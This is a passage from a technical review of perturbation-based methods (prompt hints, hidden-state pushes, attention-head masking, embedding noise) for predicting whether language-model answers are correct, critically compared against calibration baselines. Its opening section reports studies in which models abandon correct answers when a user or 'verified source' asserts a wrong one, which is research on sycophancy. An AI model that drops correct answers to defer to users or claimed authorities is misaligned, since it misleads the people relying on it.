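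But models also abandon answers they can get right. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions stating that, according to "the verified source", a wrong answer was correct. In all of the eight models except Gemini 3.1 Pro, this overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without the note. Each of those flips would be a false alarm for a stability-based predictor. The difference from the 1.3% for facts in Yang and colleagues' study probably reflects who makes the claim. In most of Kumar and Chopra's models, a verified source had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert.

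In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate switches caused by sycophancy, a learned tendency to please the user, from those caused by uncertainty. They sampled each model's answer to a multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times, then suggested a new wrong option. They attribute a switch to sycophancy if all the samples had agreed, and to uncertainty if they had not. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0% of the cases where its samples agreed and 77.2% of those where they did not. But its samples disagreed on only about 4% of the questions, so about two thirds of its switches came from questions where they had all agreed.

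This does not mean that sycophancy caused two thirds of the switches. Some switches may have corrected wrong answers, since a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times and Guo and colleagues did not separate right first answers from wrong ones. They also tested only chat-trained models, so their results cannot show that chat training caused the switches.

A third explanation is that models treat any claim in the prompt as evidence and often give it too much weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that four recent models followed a source's wrong answers more often as its stated accuracy increased. The models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please the user.

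If a model weighs hints as evidence, the wording of a distractor determines what the test measures. One of the openings in CaliDist's list is "I am 80% sure the answer is". Suppose there are three labels, and a mistaken speaker is equally likely to name either wrong one. The speaker then names label B 80% of the time when B is right and 10% of the time when A is right, so the hint should multiply the odds of B against A by eight. A model that gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.30 should switch to B, because the new odds favour B by 4 to 1. A model that gives them 0.95 and 0.03 should keep A, because the new odds still favour A by about 4 to 1. This hint therefore separates hesitant answers from firm ones, whereas a claim of 100% confidence, taken literally, should overturn both.

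CaliDist chooses the opening at random, so whether an answer flips depends partly on which opening is chosen. The openings also mix claims by a user ("I think") with claims by outside sources ("Wikipedia claims"), and models process these somewhat differently. Kumar and Chopra removed the component of Qwen3.5's internal activity that they had linked to endorsement by a source. The model then followed wrong sources 70 percentage points less often, but wrong users only 17 points less often. Shapira and colleagues found some overlap in two other models. Zeroing 1,000 weights that supported deference to users also made the models less responsive to reliable sources.

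The best hint strength also varies between models. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that conflicted with their own, using equal numbers of questions that the models had first answered correctly and incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. With a credible source, nearly all of Sonnet's answers flip, right or wrong, so a flip is almost no evidence of whether the original answer was correct. Refitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cannot fix this, so a distractor that works for one model may need different wording for another.

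## Perturbing the model's internal state instead of its prompt

Testing an answer by changing the prompt is slow because the model has to process each new version from the beginning. CaliDist needs up to 19 calls per question, and Pedapati and colleagues' classifier needs 25. Text can also be changed only in discrete steps, and Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SALMAN* that replacing a word with a synonym can shift the model's input disproportionately far. A researcher who works inside the model can change its internal values by any amount, and so can measure how large a change is needed to alter an answer.

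In ordinary use, people reword questions but don't alter the model's hidden state. An internal perturbation is a stand-in for a change of input, and it is informative about stability only if the answers that stay the same under one also tend to stay the same under the other. Most of the work described below tests whether internal stability predicts correctness, not whether it predicts stability under changes of input.

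### CCPS: pushing the final hidden state

CCPS is the hidden-state method by Khanmohammadi and colleagues mentioned earlier. It leaves the language model itself unchanged. For each token of the answer, the program does the following:

1. Feed the model the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer, and record the final hidden state $h$ that produced the token $t$.
2. Find the direction $d$, of length 1, in which the probability of $t$ falls fastest.
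3. Move the hidden state along $d$ in five steps, $h_s = h + \epsilon_s d$, where $\epsilon_s$ is 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.
4. Pass each $h_s$ through the output layer to get new logits and probabilities.
5. Summarize the original output and the five perturbed ones in 75 features.

A small neural network then converts the features into a probability that the whole answer is correct.

Only the output layer has to run again, whereas rewording the prompt requires running every layer on every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output layer contains about 525 million of the model's 8 billion weights, so running it five times takes about a third of the computation needed to process a single token.

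Of the 75 features, 12 describe the original output, including its entropy and the gap between the two highest logits. Three describe the push as a whole: how steeply the token's probability falls at the start, how far the hidden state must move before another token becomes the most probable, and how much the token's log-probability drops over all the steps. The other 60 are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, over the five steps, of 15 quantities such as the gap between the top two logits after the push. Four of these 60 are useless because they summarize the distance between the original and perturbed hidden states, which is 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 for every token unless the token's gradient is exactly zero.

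Khanmohammadi and colleagues train the network in two stages. For the first 5,000 steps, they train an encoder with a contrastive loss to compress the features so that right answers are separated from wrong ones. For another 5,000 steps, they train the encoder and a classifier together to predict correctness. For multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, the network has 9,542 weights. For open-ended answers of up to 30 tokens, it processes the features as a sequence and has about 22,000 weights. The training data are about 18,600 labelled questions from existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini graded the open-ended answers.

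### Deriving the direction

The output layer stores one vector $w_j$ for each token $j$ in the vocabulary. The token's logit is $z_j = w_j \cdot h$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_j$. The probability of $t$ falls fastest where its negative logarithm rises fastest:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_t = -w_t \cdot h + \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}$$

Differentiating with respect to $h$ gives

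$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = -w_t + \sum_j p_j w_j = \mu - w_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by their probabilities. This average includes $w_t$ itself. Taking it out gives

$$\mu - w_t = (1 - p_t)(\mu_{\text{rivals}} - w_t)$$

where $\mu_{\text{rivals}}$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors. The push therefore points from the chosen token towards its likeliest rivals. The model's confidence affects the length of the gradient, through the factor $1 - p_t$, but has no effect on the direction once the rivals' relative probabilities are fixed. CCPS records the length as a feature and then divides it out to get $d$.

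In an invented example, hidden states have two numbers, and three tokens, A, B and C, have output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If $h$ is (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as in the earlier softmax example. The model chooses A. The average vector $\mu$ is (0.67, 0.24), so the gradient is (−0.33, 0.24). Dividing it by its length, 0.41, gives $d$ = (−0.81, 0.59). After a move of length $\epsilon$, the logits are $2 - 0.81\epsilon$ for A, $1 + 0.59\epsilon$ for B and 0 for C. B overtakes A when $\epsilon$ reaches 0.72.

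If B's output vector is changed to (0.4, 0.2), its logit is still 1, so all three probabilities are unchanged, but B does not overtake A until $\epsilon$ reaches 1.59. The table shows both versions over five steps of 0.4.

| Distance moved | Probabilities of A and B, with B at (0, 1) | Probabilities of A and B, with B at (0.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 0.24 | 0.67, 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.28 |
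| 0.8 | 0.42, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.32 |
| 1.2 | 0.30, 0.59 | 0.45, 0.35 |
| 1.6 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.377, 0.379 |
| 2.0 | 0.13, 0.78 | 0.31, 0.40 |

In the second version B's vector resembles A's, so a push that lowers A's logit lowers B's as well. In general, the shortest move that lets a rival $j$ catch up with $t$ is

$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{z_t - z_j}{\lVert w_t - w_j \rVert}$$

This gives 0.71 and 1.58 in the two versions. The CCPS direction takes slightly longer because token C pulls it a little off course.

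The distance to a flip is therefore roughly the gap between two logits divided by the distance between the corresponding output vectors. When answers are open-ended, the competing token could be any token, and the divisor varies widely. In a multiple-choice test, the competing tokens are nearly always the same few letters, so the divisor takes only a few values. The flip distance is then little more than a rescaled logit gap, which is already one of the 12 original features.

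### The same information in a more convenient form

The derivation and all 75 features use only the final hidden state, the chosen token and the output layer. The output layer is the same for all questions, so the hidden state and the token determine every feature, and the features contain no further information about how the model handled the question. CCPS perturbs the hidden state after the model has processed the question. By contrast, a reworded prompt makes the model process the question again, and it may then retrieve a different fact or follow a different line of reasoning.

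The perturbation can still be useful, because a classifier learns from a limited number of examples. Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. To calculate a flip distance from them, a classifier would have to learn the relevant output vectors from about 18,600 labelled answers, whereas CCPS supplies the distance directly. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a classifier trained on the final hidden state had an AUROC of about 0.50, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for CCPS. Extra information cannot explain that gap. But the hidden-state classifier's accuracy almost equalled the share of right answers, as if it had labelled every answer as correct, so its training may have failed. The hidden-state classifier that Sam and colleagues trained reached 0.978 on one dataset.

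Khanmohammadi and colleagues examined the features with SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. The entropy of the original output was important across models and datasets, and higher entropy indicated a wrong answer. Many of the other leading features came from the perturbed states. A larger gap between the top two logits after the perturbation and a longer distance to a flip indicated a right answer. However, their plots show the correlation between each feature's value and its SHAP value. This correlation measures how consistently a feature shifts the prediction in one direction, so even a feature with a tiny effect can have a correlation close to 1. They do not report training the same network on only the 12 original features, which would show what the perturbation contributes.

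They name several limitations. The method needs access to the model's internals and a separate gradient for each token. The radius of 20 and the number of steps may need retuning for other models or tasks. The features can only be as good as the hidden state, which may not reflect the model's certainty. They also suggest perturbing earlier layers, so that the perturbation affects some of the computation that leads to the answer.

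### ASMI: switching off attention heads

In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) perturb an earlier layer. Their method, ASMI, acts on attention heads, the components of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Many heads do overlapping work, so losing a few should not change a well-supported answer, but it should change one that depends on a particular head.

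The program lets the model answer normally and keeps that answer fixed. It then switches off a random selection of attention heads in one layer, about 60% of the way through the model, and recomputes the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It does this for 40 selections, each time switching off each of the layer's 32 heads with probability 0.15. Kim and colleagues chose 40 and 0.15 so that a selection usually removes at most a quarter of the heads, and there is at least a 95% probability that every head is switched off at least once.

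If $p^{(s)}$ is the distribution over next tokens under selection $s$, $\bar p$ is the average of the $S$ distributions, and $H$ is entropy, the disagreement at that token is

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\bigl(p^{(s)}\bigr)$$

This is the mutual information between the selection of heads and the next token. Suppose three of four selections give France a probability of 0.9 and Denmark 0.1, while the fourth gives the reverse. The average distribution is 0.7 to 0.3, which has an entropy of 0.61. Each separate distribution has an entropy of 0.33, so the disagreement, computed from unrounded values, is 0.29. If all four selections had given 0.7 to 0.3, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. The measure therefore distinguishes a model whose predictions are uncertain under every selection from one whose predictions are confident but differ between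 selections.

Some disagreement is only about wording, such as "sleep" against "sleeping". To discount this, the main version of the method, Sem-ASMI, multiplies MI by $1 - A$, where $A$ is the average similarity between the tokens that different selections favour. It then averages the result over the answer. Sem-ASMI needs no training or labelled examples, but its output is not a probability.

ASMI avoids repeated full model runs but doesn't save much computation. The layers below the masked one run once and the layers above it run 40 times, for about 16 times the computation of an ordinary scoring pass. The 40 passes run in parallel, which shortens the running time. On CoQA, where inputs are long, ASMI took 6.4 seconds to answer and score a question, compared with 8.7 for semantic entropy with ten sampled answers. On SQuAD, where inputs are shorter, ASMI took 2.5 seconds and semantic entropy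 took 2.2.

### Does fragility add anything to confidence?

ASMI scores closely track ordinary entropy, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 across tokens on CoQA. To test whether ASMI adds information beyond simpler measures, Kim and colleagues predicted each answer's ASMI score from the answer's probability and entropy, then subtracted the prediction. They measured how well the remainder alone separated wrong answers from right ones.

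| Dataset | AUROC of the remainder, Qwen3-4B | AUROC of the remainder, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BabiQA (short artificial stories) | 0.589 | 0.603 |
| CoQA | 0.549 | 0.517 |
| SQuAD | 0.550 and 0.501 (two runs) | 0.543 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 0.495 | 0.511 |

On the three datasets where the answer lies in a supplied passage, the remainder usually did slightly better than chance. For Qwen3-8B on CoQA, the confidence interval includes 0.5. For Qwen3-4B on SQuAD, the effect was detectable with one random draw of head selections but not with another. Adding ASMI to the two simpler measures raised AUROC by at most 0.020. On TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory, the remainder had no predictive value.

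Fragility adds information beyond confidence mainly for confident answers. Kim and colleagues split BabiQA answers at median confidence and median fragility. Among the confident answers, 31% of the fragile ones were wrong, compared with 10% of the rest. In one case the model answered "bedroom", as did most selections of heads, but a minority gave the right answer, "garden".

A user could use this by keeping the more confident half of the answers, then discarding the more fragile half of those. The table gives the error rate among the remaining answers for Qwen3-4B.

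| Dataset | Confident half (%) | After discarding by fragility (%) | After discarding by entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| CoQA | 13.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 34.4 | 14.7 | 13.3 |

BabiQA has 1,000 questions, so the final 250 answers contained about 14 errors with fragility and 23 with entropy.

But when Kim and colleagues put confidence, entropy and ASMI into one logistic regression for all the answers, ASMI did not improve the predictions. They think its effect was averaged out, because the regression gives fragility a single weight even though it helps mainly when confidence is high. The same could happen to any stability feature in this kind of classifier. Adding the product of confidence and fragility as a feature, or using decision trees, would let the effect of fragility vary with confidence.

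### Answers from a passage and answers from memory

Kim and colleagues predicted that ASMI would work when the model takes its answer from a supplied passage and fail when the model recalls the answer. Attention heads carry information from the passage to the answer, while earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge in a different part of each layer.

They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which compares the gain from rejecting answers in order of their score with the gain from rejecting them in a perfect order. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Each cell gives the result for Sem-ASMI, then the result for the answer's probability, which requires no extra computation.

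| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.52, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.66, 0.48 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55, 0.53 | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.66, 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.69, 0.18 | 0.27, 0.58 | 0.71, 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53, 0.52 | 0.83, 0.65 | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.78, 0.78 |

Sem-ASMI beat the free measure in ten of twelve cases with a passage, though often narrowly, and in none without one. One large lead, for Llama 2 on SQuAD, was due in large part to the free measure doing poorly there, because 28.5% of the answers were blank and wrong answers were much shorter than right ones, which distorts any score that depends on length. Compared with the best of 17 existing methods in each case, the best version of ASMI led or tied in eight of the twelve cases with a passage. Its lead was statistically significant in three cases,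 and it was significantly behind in four, three of them on SQuAD.

The fourth deficit was for Llama 2 on BabiQA. Switching off heads hardly changed that model's output, and the average disagreement was 0.002 for both right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B it was 0.014 for right answers and 0.022 for wrong ones. A user could take near-zero disagreement as a sign, before any labelling, that the method will not work on a particular model. Kim and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the result, and they have just one example.

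TriviaQA lacks passages, but it also differs from the other datasets in other ways, so Kim and colleagues also tested 5,000 SQuAD questions with their passages removed. Sem-ASMI trailed the free measure by 0.034 with the passages, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.054 without them, which was. They take this as confirming the boundary, but the two deficits differ by only 0.020 and their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the contrast with TriviaQA remains the stronger evidence.

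Answers from memory can change when a few attention heads are switched off. Kim and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the highest disagreement in each dataset and switched off the four heads that mattered most to each token. On TriviaQA, 57% of these tokens changed, compared with 19% to 41% on the other datasets. Yet this fragility did not help predict errors on TriviaQA beyond what confidence and entropy already provided. They suggest that heads extract a remembered fact in much the same way whether the model knows it well or badly. Paraphrasing had a similar weakness on SimpleQA, another test of memory, where right answers were often less stable than wrong ones.

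All four models were base models without chat training, and most answers were a few words long. Kim and colleagues leave chat models and longer reasoning to future work.

### Perturbing the embeddings to find a wrong step

A user may want to know where a model's written reasoning went wrong as well as whether its answer is right. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for unstable tokens by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. A change there passes through the whole model, as a reworded prompt does.

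The method has two versions, one random and one adversarial. The random version adds a little noise to every embedding in the question and the response, repeats this 20 times, and measures how much each token's log-probability varies. The adversarial version calculates the direction that makes the whole response less probable, moves every embedding slightly that way, and measures how far each token's log-probability falls. The adversarial version needs only one forward and one backward pass, which took 0.28 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 12.8 seconds to generate the response.

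In one example, two players in a game swapped positions and the model wrongly placed Claire at "left midfielder". Adding noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of the correct word by about as much. The same response also had a sentence beginning with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. Noise hardly changed this probability, but a method based on token probability would have flagged "At" before "left".

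Wen and colleagues collected 300 responses with errors in mathematics and 300 with errors in logic from each of three open models. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response, and people who checked 180 of these labels agreed with 93.9% of them. The adversarial version ranked the first wrong sentence among the 10% most suspicious sentences in 34% to 45% of responses, depending on the model and task. No existing method in the comparison exceeded 31%. On graduate-level science questions with two newer models, the adversarial version did so in 32% and 36% of responses, compared with 23% and 30% for the best existing method.

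In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues tested stability itself. They took responses in which every step was correct, from questions where the model's sampled answers often disagreed, and had the model regenerate each flagged step ten times. For Llama on mathematics, the least reliable step among the flagged 10% went wrong in 31% of the new attempts on average, compared with 23% for the best alternative. The perturbation therefore identified some correct steps that the model would not reliably repeat.

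The method was worse at detecting factual errors. When the models wrote biographies of celebrities, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68 for detecting false claims, while a method that compares several sampled biographies scored 0.78 to 0.89. ASMI failed similarly on TriviaQA. Disturbing the text before a reasoning step can expose a weak inference because the step depends on that text, but an invented date of birth may depend on little except the person's name.

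The scores only rank the steps within one response. Wen and colleagues warn that the scores may not be comparable between questions, so they cannot serve as confidence scores without further work.

### A safety margin for a single token

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, return to the final hidden state and ask how far it can move before the output changes by more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$. They do not move it. They use the same average output vector $\mu$ as in the CCPS derivation and calculate a margin from a formula:

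$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\lVert w_i - \mu\rVert^2}}$$

The expression under the root measures how sensitive all the token probabilities are to a small change in the hidden state. With $\epsilon = 1$, the value Liu and colleagues use, the two versions of the three-token example have margins of 2.7 and 5.0. The second version is more stable by this measure, as it is by flip distance. But the most probable token changes at distances of 0.72 and 1.59 respectively, well below the margins. The margin is therefore useful for comparing tokens, but it is not the distance at which an answer flips.

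The margin is also hard to interpret as a measure of certainty. When a model spreads its probability over many tokens, every $p_i$ is small, so no single probability can change much and the margin is large. If all the output vectors are equally far from their average, a model that splits its probability evenly among 100 tokens has a margin five times as large as one that splits it evenly among four. Across 309 varied prompts, the margin correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens. In a separate set of 360 prompts where the model was confident, that correlation was only 0.08, and the margin instead rose with the gap between the top two logits, with a correlation of 0.62. A high margin can therefore occur either when the model strongly favors one token or when it favors none, and a classifier would also need the entropy to distinguish the two cases.

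Wrong answers can have very large margins too. Liu and colleagues varied the prompt for one arithmetic problem that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly with a margin of 8.2. Adding the clarification "(7 days)" made the answer wrong and raised the margin to 47. Another version, which had no worked examples and included an instruction to use algebra, produced a wrong answer with a margin of 49,450.

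### The missing link to reworded prompts

Among these methods, only the one from Liu and colleagues comes with direct evidence that internal stability is associated with stability under changed prompts. They edited prompts to raise both accuracy and the margin, then perturbed the edited prompts. On MMLU questions that had been difficult for the model, the average margin rose from 1,983 to 2,734 and the performance loss under perturbation fell from 30% to 10%. They call these figures illustrative. Accuracy also rose from 40% to 70%, so the prompts may have become more robust because they were better, not because the margin was larger.

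A second comparison partly deals with this. Prompts chosen for a high margin had an average accuracy of 72%, and their lowest accuracy under perturbation was 65%. Prompts chosen to make the right answer more probable had a similar average, 70%, but their lowest accuracy under perturbation was 40%. This supports using the margin to choose between prompts, but it does not show that the margin can be used to identify which answers to a given prompt will flip.

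It may be hard to predict from flip distance whether an answer will survive rewording. CCPS pushes the hidden state in the most damaging direction for the chosen token, but a rewording moves it in whatever direction the new words produce. If that direction were random, only about 1/64 of the movement would typically lie along the CCPS direction, since Llama's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and the square root of 4,096 is 64. Real rewordings are not random, and some may move the state a long way towards a rival answer. An answer with a short flip distance could therefore survive every paraphrase, and one with a long flip distance could change as soon as a rewording changes how the model processes the question.

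Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not compare their flip distances with the effects of rewording. The comparison would be simple to run on an open model by calculating the flip distance for each original answer, collecting answers to ten paraphrases with sampling turned off, and measuring how well the distance predicts which answers change. To be worth using, the flip distance would have to predict these changes better than the gap between the top two logits, which the model already provides.

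## Whether the gains survive a fair comparison with calibration methods

A language model provides confidence scores with little computation, and methods for correcting those scores existed long before prompt perturbation. A stability-based predictor is worth the extra computation only if it beats the corrected scores. Several published comparisons instead test a predictor trained on labelled answers against scores that were never fitted to labels, which are much easier to beat.

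### The methods to beat

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T, before the softmax. A researcher chooses the T that makes the right answers in a labelled set as probable as possible. With T = 2, the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The most probable answer stays the same. Vector scaling, an extension for tasks with fixed labels, gives each label its own multiplier and offset.

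Platt scaling passes a score through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, where the height of each step is the accuracy of the labelled answers in that range of scores. It can follow any rising pattern but overfits more easily than Platt scaling when labels are few. Both methods work on any numerical score, including one that a model generates as text. Neither method changes AUROC much, because a rising curve keeps the answers in the same order.

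Four common scores need no labels:

- Stated confidence is a percentage that the model gives when asked. Wang and Stengel-Eskin note that it is often high on questions where accuracy is low.
- Self-consistency samples many answers and uses the share of the most common one. If 12 of 15 samples agree, the score is 0.8.
- Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Eight answers of "France" and two of "Denmark" give 0.50, and ten identical answers give 0.
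- P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

The quality of the sampling scores depends on the model. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that the share of samples with the most common meaning is well calibrated for base models. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both break this calibration.

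The remaining methods require training and access to the model's internals. SAPLMA trains a probe to predict from a hidden state whether an answer is right. LitCab adds a trained layer that adjusts the logit of every token, and uses the geometric mean of the answer's adjusted token probabilities as the confidence score. Its training requires several wrong answers per question. Calibration tuning fine-tunes the language model to answer the P(True) question correctly, with a penalty that keeps its other behaviour close to the original.

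| Method | Labelled answers | Access | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | yes | logits | 1 |
| Platt scaling, isotonic regression | yes | any score | as for the score |
| Stated confidence | no | text | 1 |
| Self-consistency | no | text | often 15 to 40 |
| Semantic entropy | no | text | 5 or more |
| P(True) | no | token probabilities | 2 |
| SAPLMA | yes | hidden states | 1 |
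| LitCab | yes, with wrong answers | hidden states and logits | 1 |
| Calibration tuning | yes | model weights | 2 |
| Pedapati and colleagues | 1,000 | text | 25 |
| CCPS | about 18,600 | hidden states and output layer | 1, plus extra output-layer runs |
| CaliDist | 200 | text or token probabilities | 3 to 19 |

### What a fair test holds equal

A fair test gives each method the same labelled answers. The simplest way to use them with a score that normally needs no labels is to fit Platt scaling to it. Without this step, a lower ECE may show only that labels help calibration. The methods should also have the same number of model calls and the same access to the model, since a probe that reads hidden states may use information that is unavailable to black-box methods.

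Even with all of this equal, a stability feature may add no information beyond the model's confidence. To check, one can directly compare a predictor trained on confidence alone with one trained on confidence plus the feature. Kim and colleagues ran a similar check for ASMI.

The constant score from the earlier example, which had an ECE of zero, is another useful yardstick. If a model's accuracy is $a$ and every answer receives the score $a$, the Brier score is

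$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a)$$

Anyone with a few hundred labelled answers can estimate the model's average accuracy $a$ and come close to this. A predictor that lowers ECE without beating $a(1-a)$ on the Brier score captures little more than that average.

### Trained on 1,000 labels, compared with scores trained on none

Pedapati and colleagues compared their classifier with seven scores. Three are calculated directly from repeated samples (the number of distinct meanings, the average word overlap and semantic entropy), three come from graphs of the similarities between samples, and the last is stated confidence averaged over five estimates. The table averages the results over their four question-answering datasets. The baseline is whichever of the seven scores did best on each dataset and measure.

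| Model | AUROC, best existing score | AUROC, classifier | ECE, best existing score | ECE, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.765 | 0.870 | 0.088 | 0.035 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.805 | 0.888 | 0.068 | 0.030 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4 | 0.903 | 0.938 | 0.050 | 0.018 |

The classifier had the higher AUROC in all 16 combinations, by seven points on average. Its lead was smallest for GPT-4, the strongest model, at 3.5 points. On summarization, it beat the existing scores for Pegasus, but for BART it trailed word overlap by two points on one dataset and three on the other.

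The ECE results are weak evidence that perturbation improves calibration. The classifier used 1,000 labelled answers to learn to output probabilities. A count of distinct meanings is not a probability, and Pedapati and colleagues do not explain how they converted such scores to probabilities before computing ECE. Applying Platt scaling to the baseline scores with the same 1,000 labels might have removed most of the gap.

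Rescaling the scores could not have closed the gap in AUROC, because it does not reorder the answers. But labels can also be used to train a classifier to combine features. Logistic regression on the seven existing scores would have had the same advantage, and Pedapati and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their results therefore do not separate the effect of perturbing prompts from the effect of training on several features together.

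The results for one combination, Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, separate the effect of the perturbations from that of the labels. The only feature with noticeable weight was word overlap after sentence reordering. A logistic regression on one feature ranks examples in the same order as that feature, so the AUROC of 0.80 comes from the feature itself. Word overlap among answers sampled repeatedly from the unchanged prompt had an AUROC of 0.70. This is good evidence that reordering the passage improved the prediction, although the labels still helped to select that feature from eleven.

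Pedapati and colleagues also repeated the comparison with equal numbers of queries, and the classifier still led. All seven existing scores had the same AUROC as before, to two decimal places, in 14 of the 16 combinations, and none changed by more than 0.01 in the other two. Such close agreement is surprising for a measure like the number of distinct meanings, which can take more values when there are more answers, even though extra samples often bring diminishing returns. Pedapati and colleagues did not report ECE for this comparison.

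For Llama 2 on SQuAD, the classifier's area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) is 0.68 and the best existing score's is 0.37, though their AUROCs differ by only nine points. The weakest of the seven has an AUARC of 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.58. A score that ranks better than chance normally has an AUARC above the model's accuracy, so the accuracy was probably below 0.28. If the accuracy is $a$, ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one gives an AUARC of $a - a\ln a$. At $a = 0.28$ this is 0.64, which is lower than the classifier's 0.68. One possible explanation is that the classifier and the existing scores were tested on different answers or labels, which would also affect the AUROC comparison.

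### CCPS against other trained methods

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained CCPS on the same labelled data as LitCab, SAPLMA and calibration tuning, and for the same 10,000 steps. They tested the methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and on an open-ended version of MMLU. The table gives ECE in percentage points and then AUROC, both averaged over subjects.

| Test and model | LitCab | Calibration tuning | CCPS |
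|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9, 0.771 | 10.7, 0.628 | 6.5, 0.771 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 14B | 45.6, 0.653 | 12.1, 0.648 | 6.3, 0.816 |
| MMLU, Mistral Small 24B | 13.5, 0.782 | 8.2, 0.565 | 5.8, 0.833 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 32B | 43.2, 0.672 | 45.2, 0.516 | 6.3, 0.828 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6, 0.636 | 21.5, 0.573 | 4.5, 0.679 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B | 49.7, 0.680 | 20.4, 0.566 | 4.2, 0.740 |
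| MMLU-Pro, Mistral Small 24B | 32.2, 0.601 | 17.8, 0.543 | 4.5, 0.772 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 32B | 48.4, 0.703 | 38.0, 0.499 | 4.6, 0.778 |
| Open-ended, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8, 0.660 | 8.8, 0.709 | 8.0, 0.693 |
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5 14B | 34.4, 0.625 | 9.4, 0.693 | 6.7, 0.666 |
| Open-ended, Mistral Small 24B | 11.2, 0.664 | 10.8, 0.682 | 6.8, 0.714 |
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5 32B | 28.4, 0.623 | 22.9, 0.563 | 8.7, 0.664 |

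CCPS has the lowest ECE in all twelve rows and ranks answers best in nine. In the other three, it ties with LitCab for Llama on MMLU and loses to calibration tuning for Llama and the smaller Qwen model on open-ended questions. CCPS also trains far fewer weights than the other two methods. For Llama, LitCab trains 525 million and calibration tuning about 4.2 million.

The headline result is a 55% average reduction in ECE compared with the strongest earlier method. This figure matches the table if the strongest method is the better of LitCab and calibration tuning in each row. But for Qwen2.5 32B, some of the other methods had a lower ECE than either. If the strongest method is chosen from all nine existing methods, the average reduction is about 51%.

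The more serious problem is that most of those nine methods were weak. On multiple-choice MMLU, the seven methods other than LitCab and calibration tuning, including P(True) and three versions of SAPLMA, had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57, so they ranked correct answers above incorrect ones little better than chance. Calibration tuning may also have failed to train for Qwen2.5 32B. Its ECE of 45.2 and AUROC of 0.516 on MMLU are close to the 44.0 and 0.521 of P(True), which uses the same question without training.

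Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not report an obvious baseline for multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen letter, which gives a confidence score without extra computation. Their version of temperature scaling is not a substitute, because it rescales the yes-or-no probabilities from P(True) and not those of the original answer. LitCab is the closest substitute because it starts from the letter's probability and adjusts it, and its tie with CCPS on Llama suggests that the plain probability could be a strong baseline there. The comparison therefore does not establish that perturbing the hidden state improves confidence estimates.

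The open-ended test was hard enough that neither method did much better than a constant confidence score. Llama got 30% of those questions right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.30 would produce a Brier score of about 0.21. CCPS scored 0.202 and calibration tuning 0.211. On multiple-choice MMLU, where Llama got 64% right, the equivalent constant would score 0.229 and CCPS scored 0.171, a much clearer gain.

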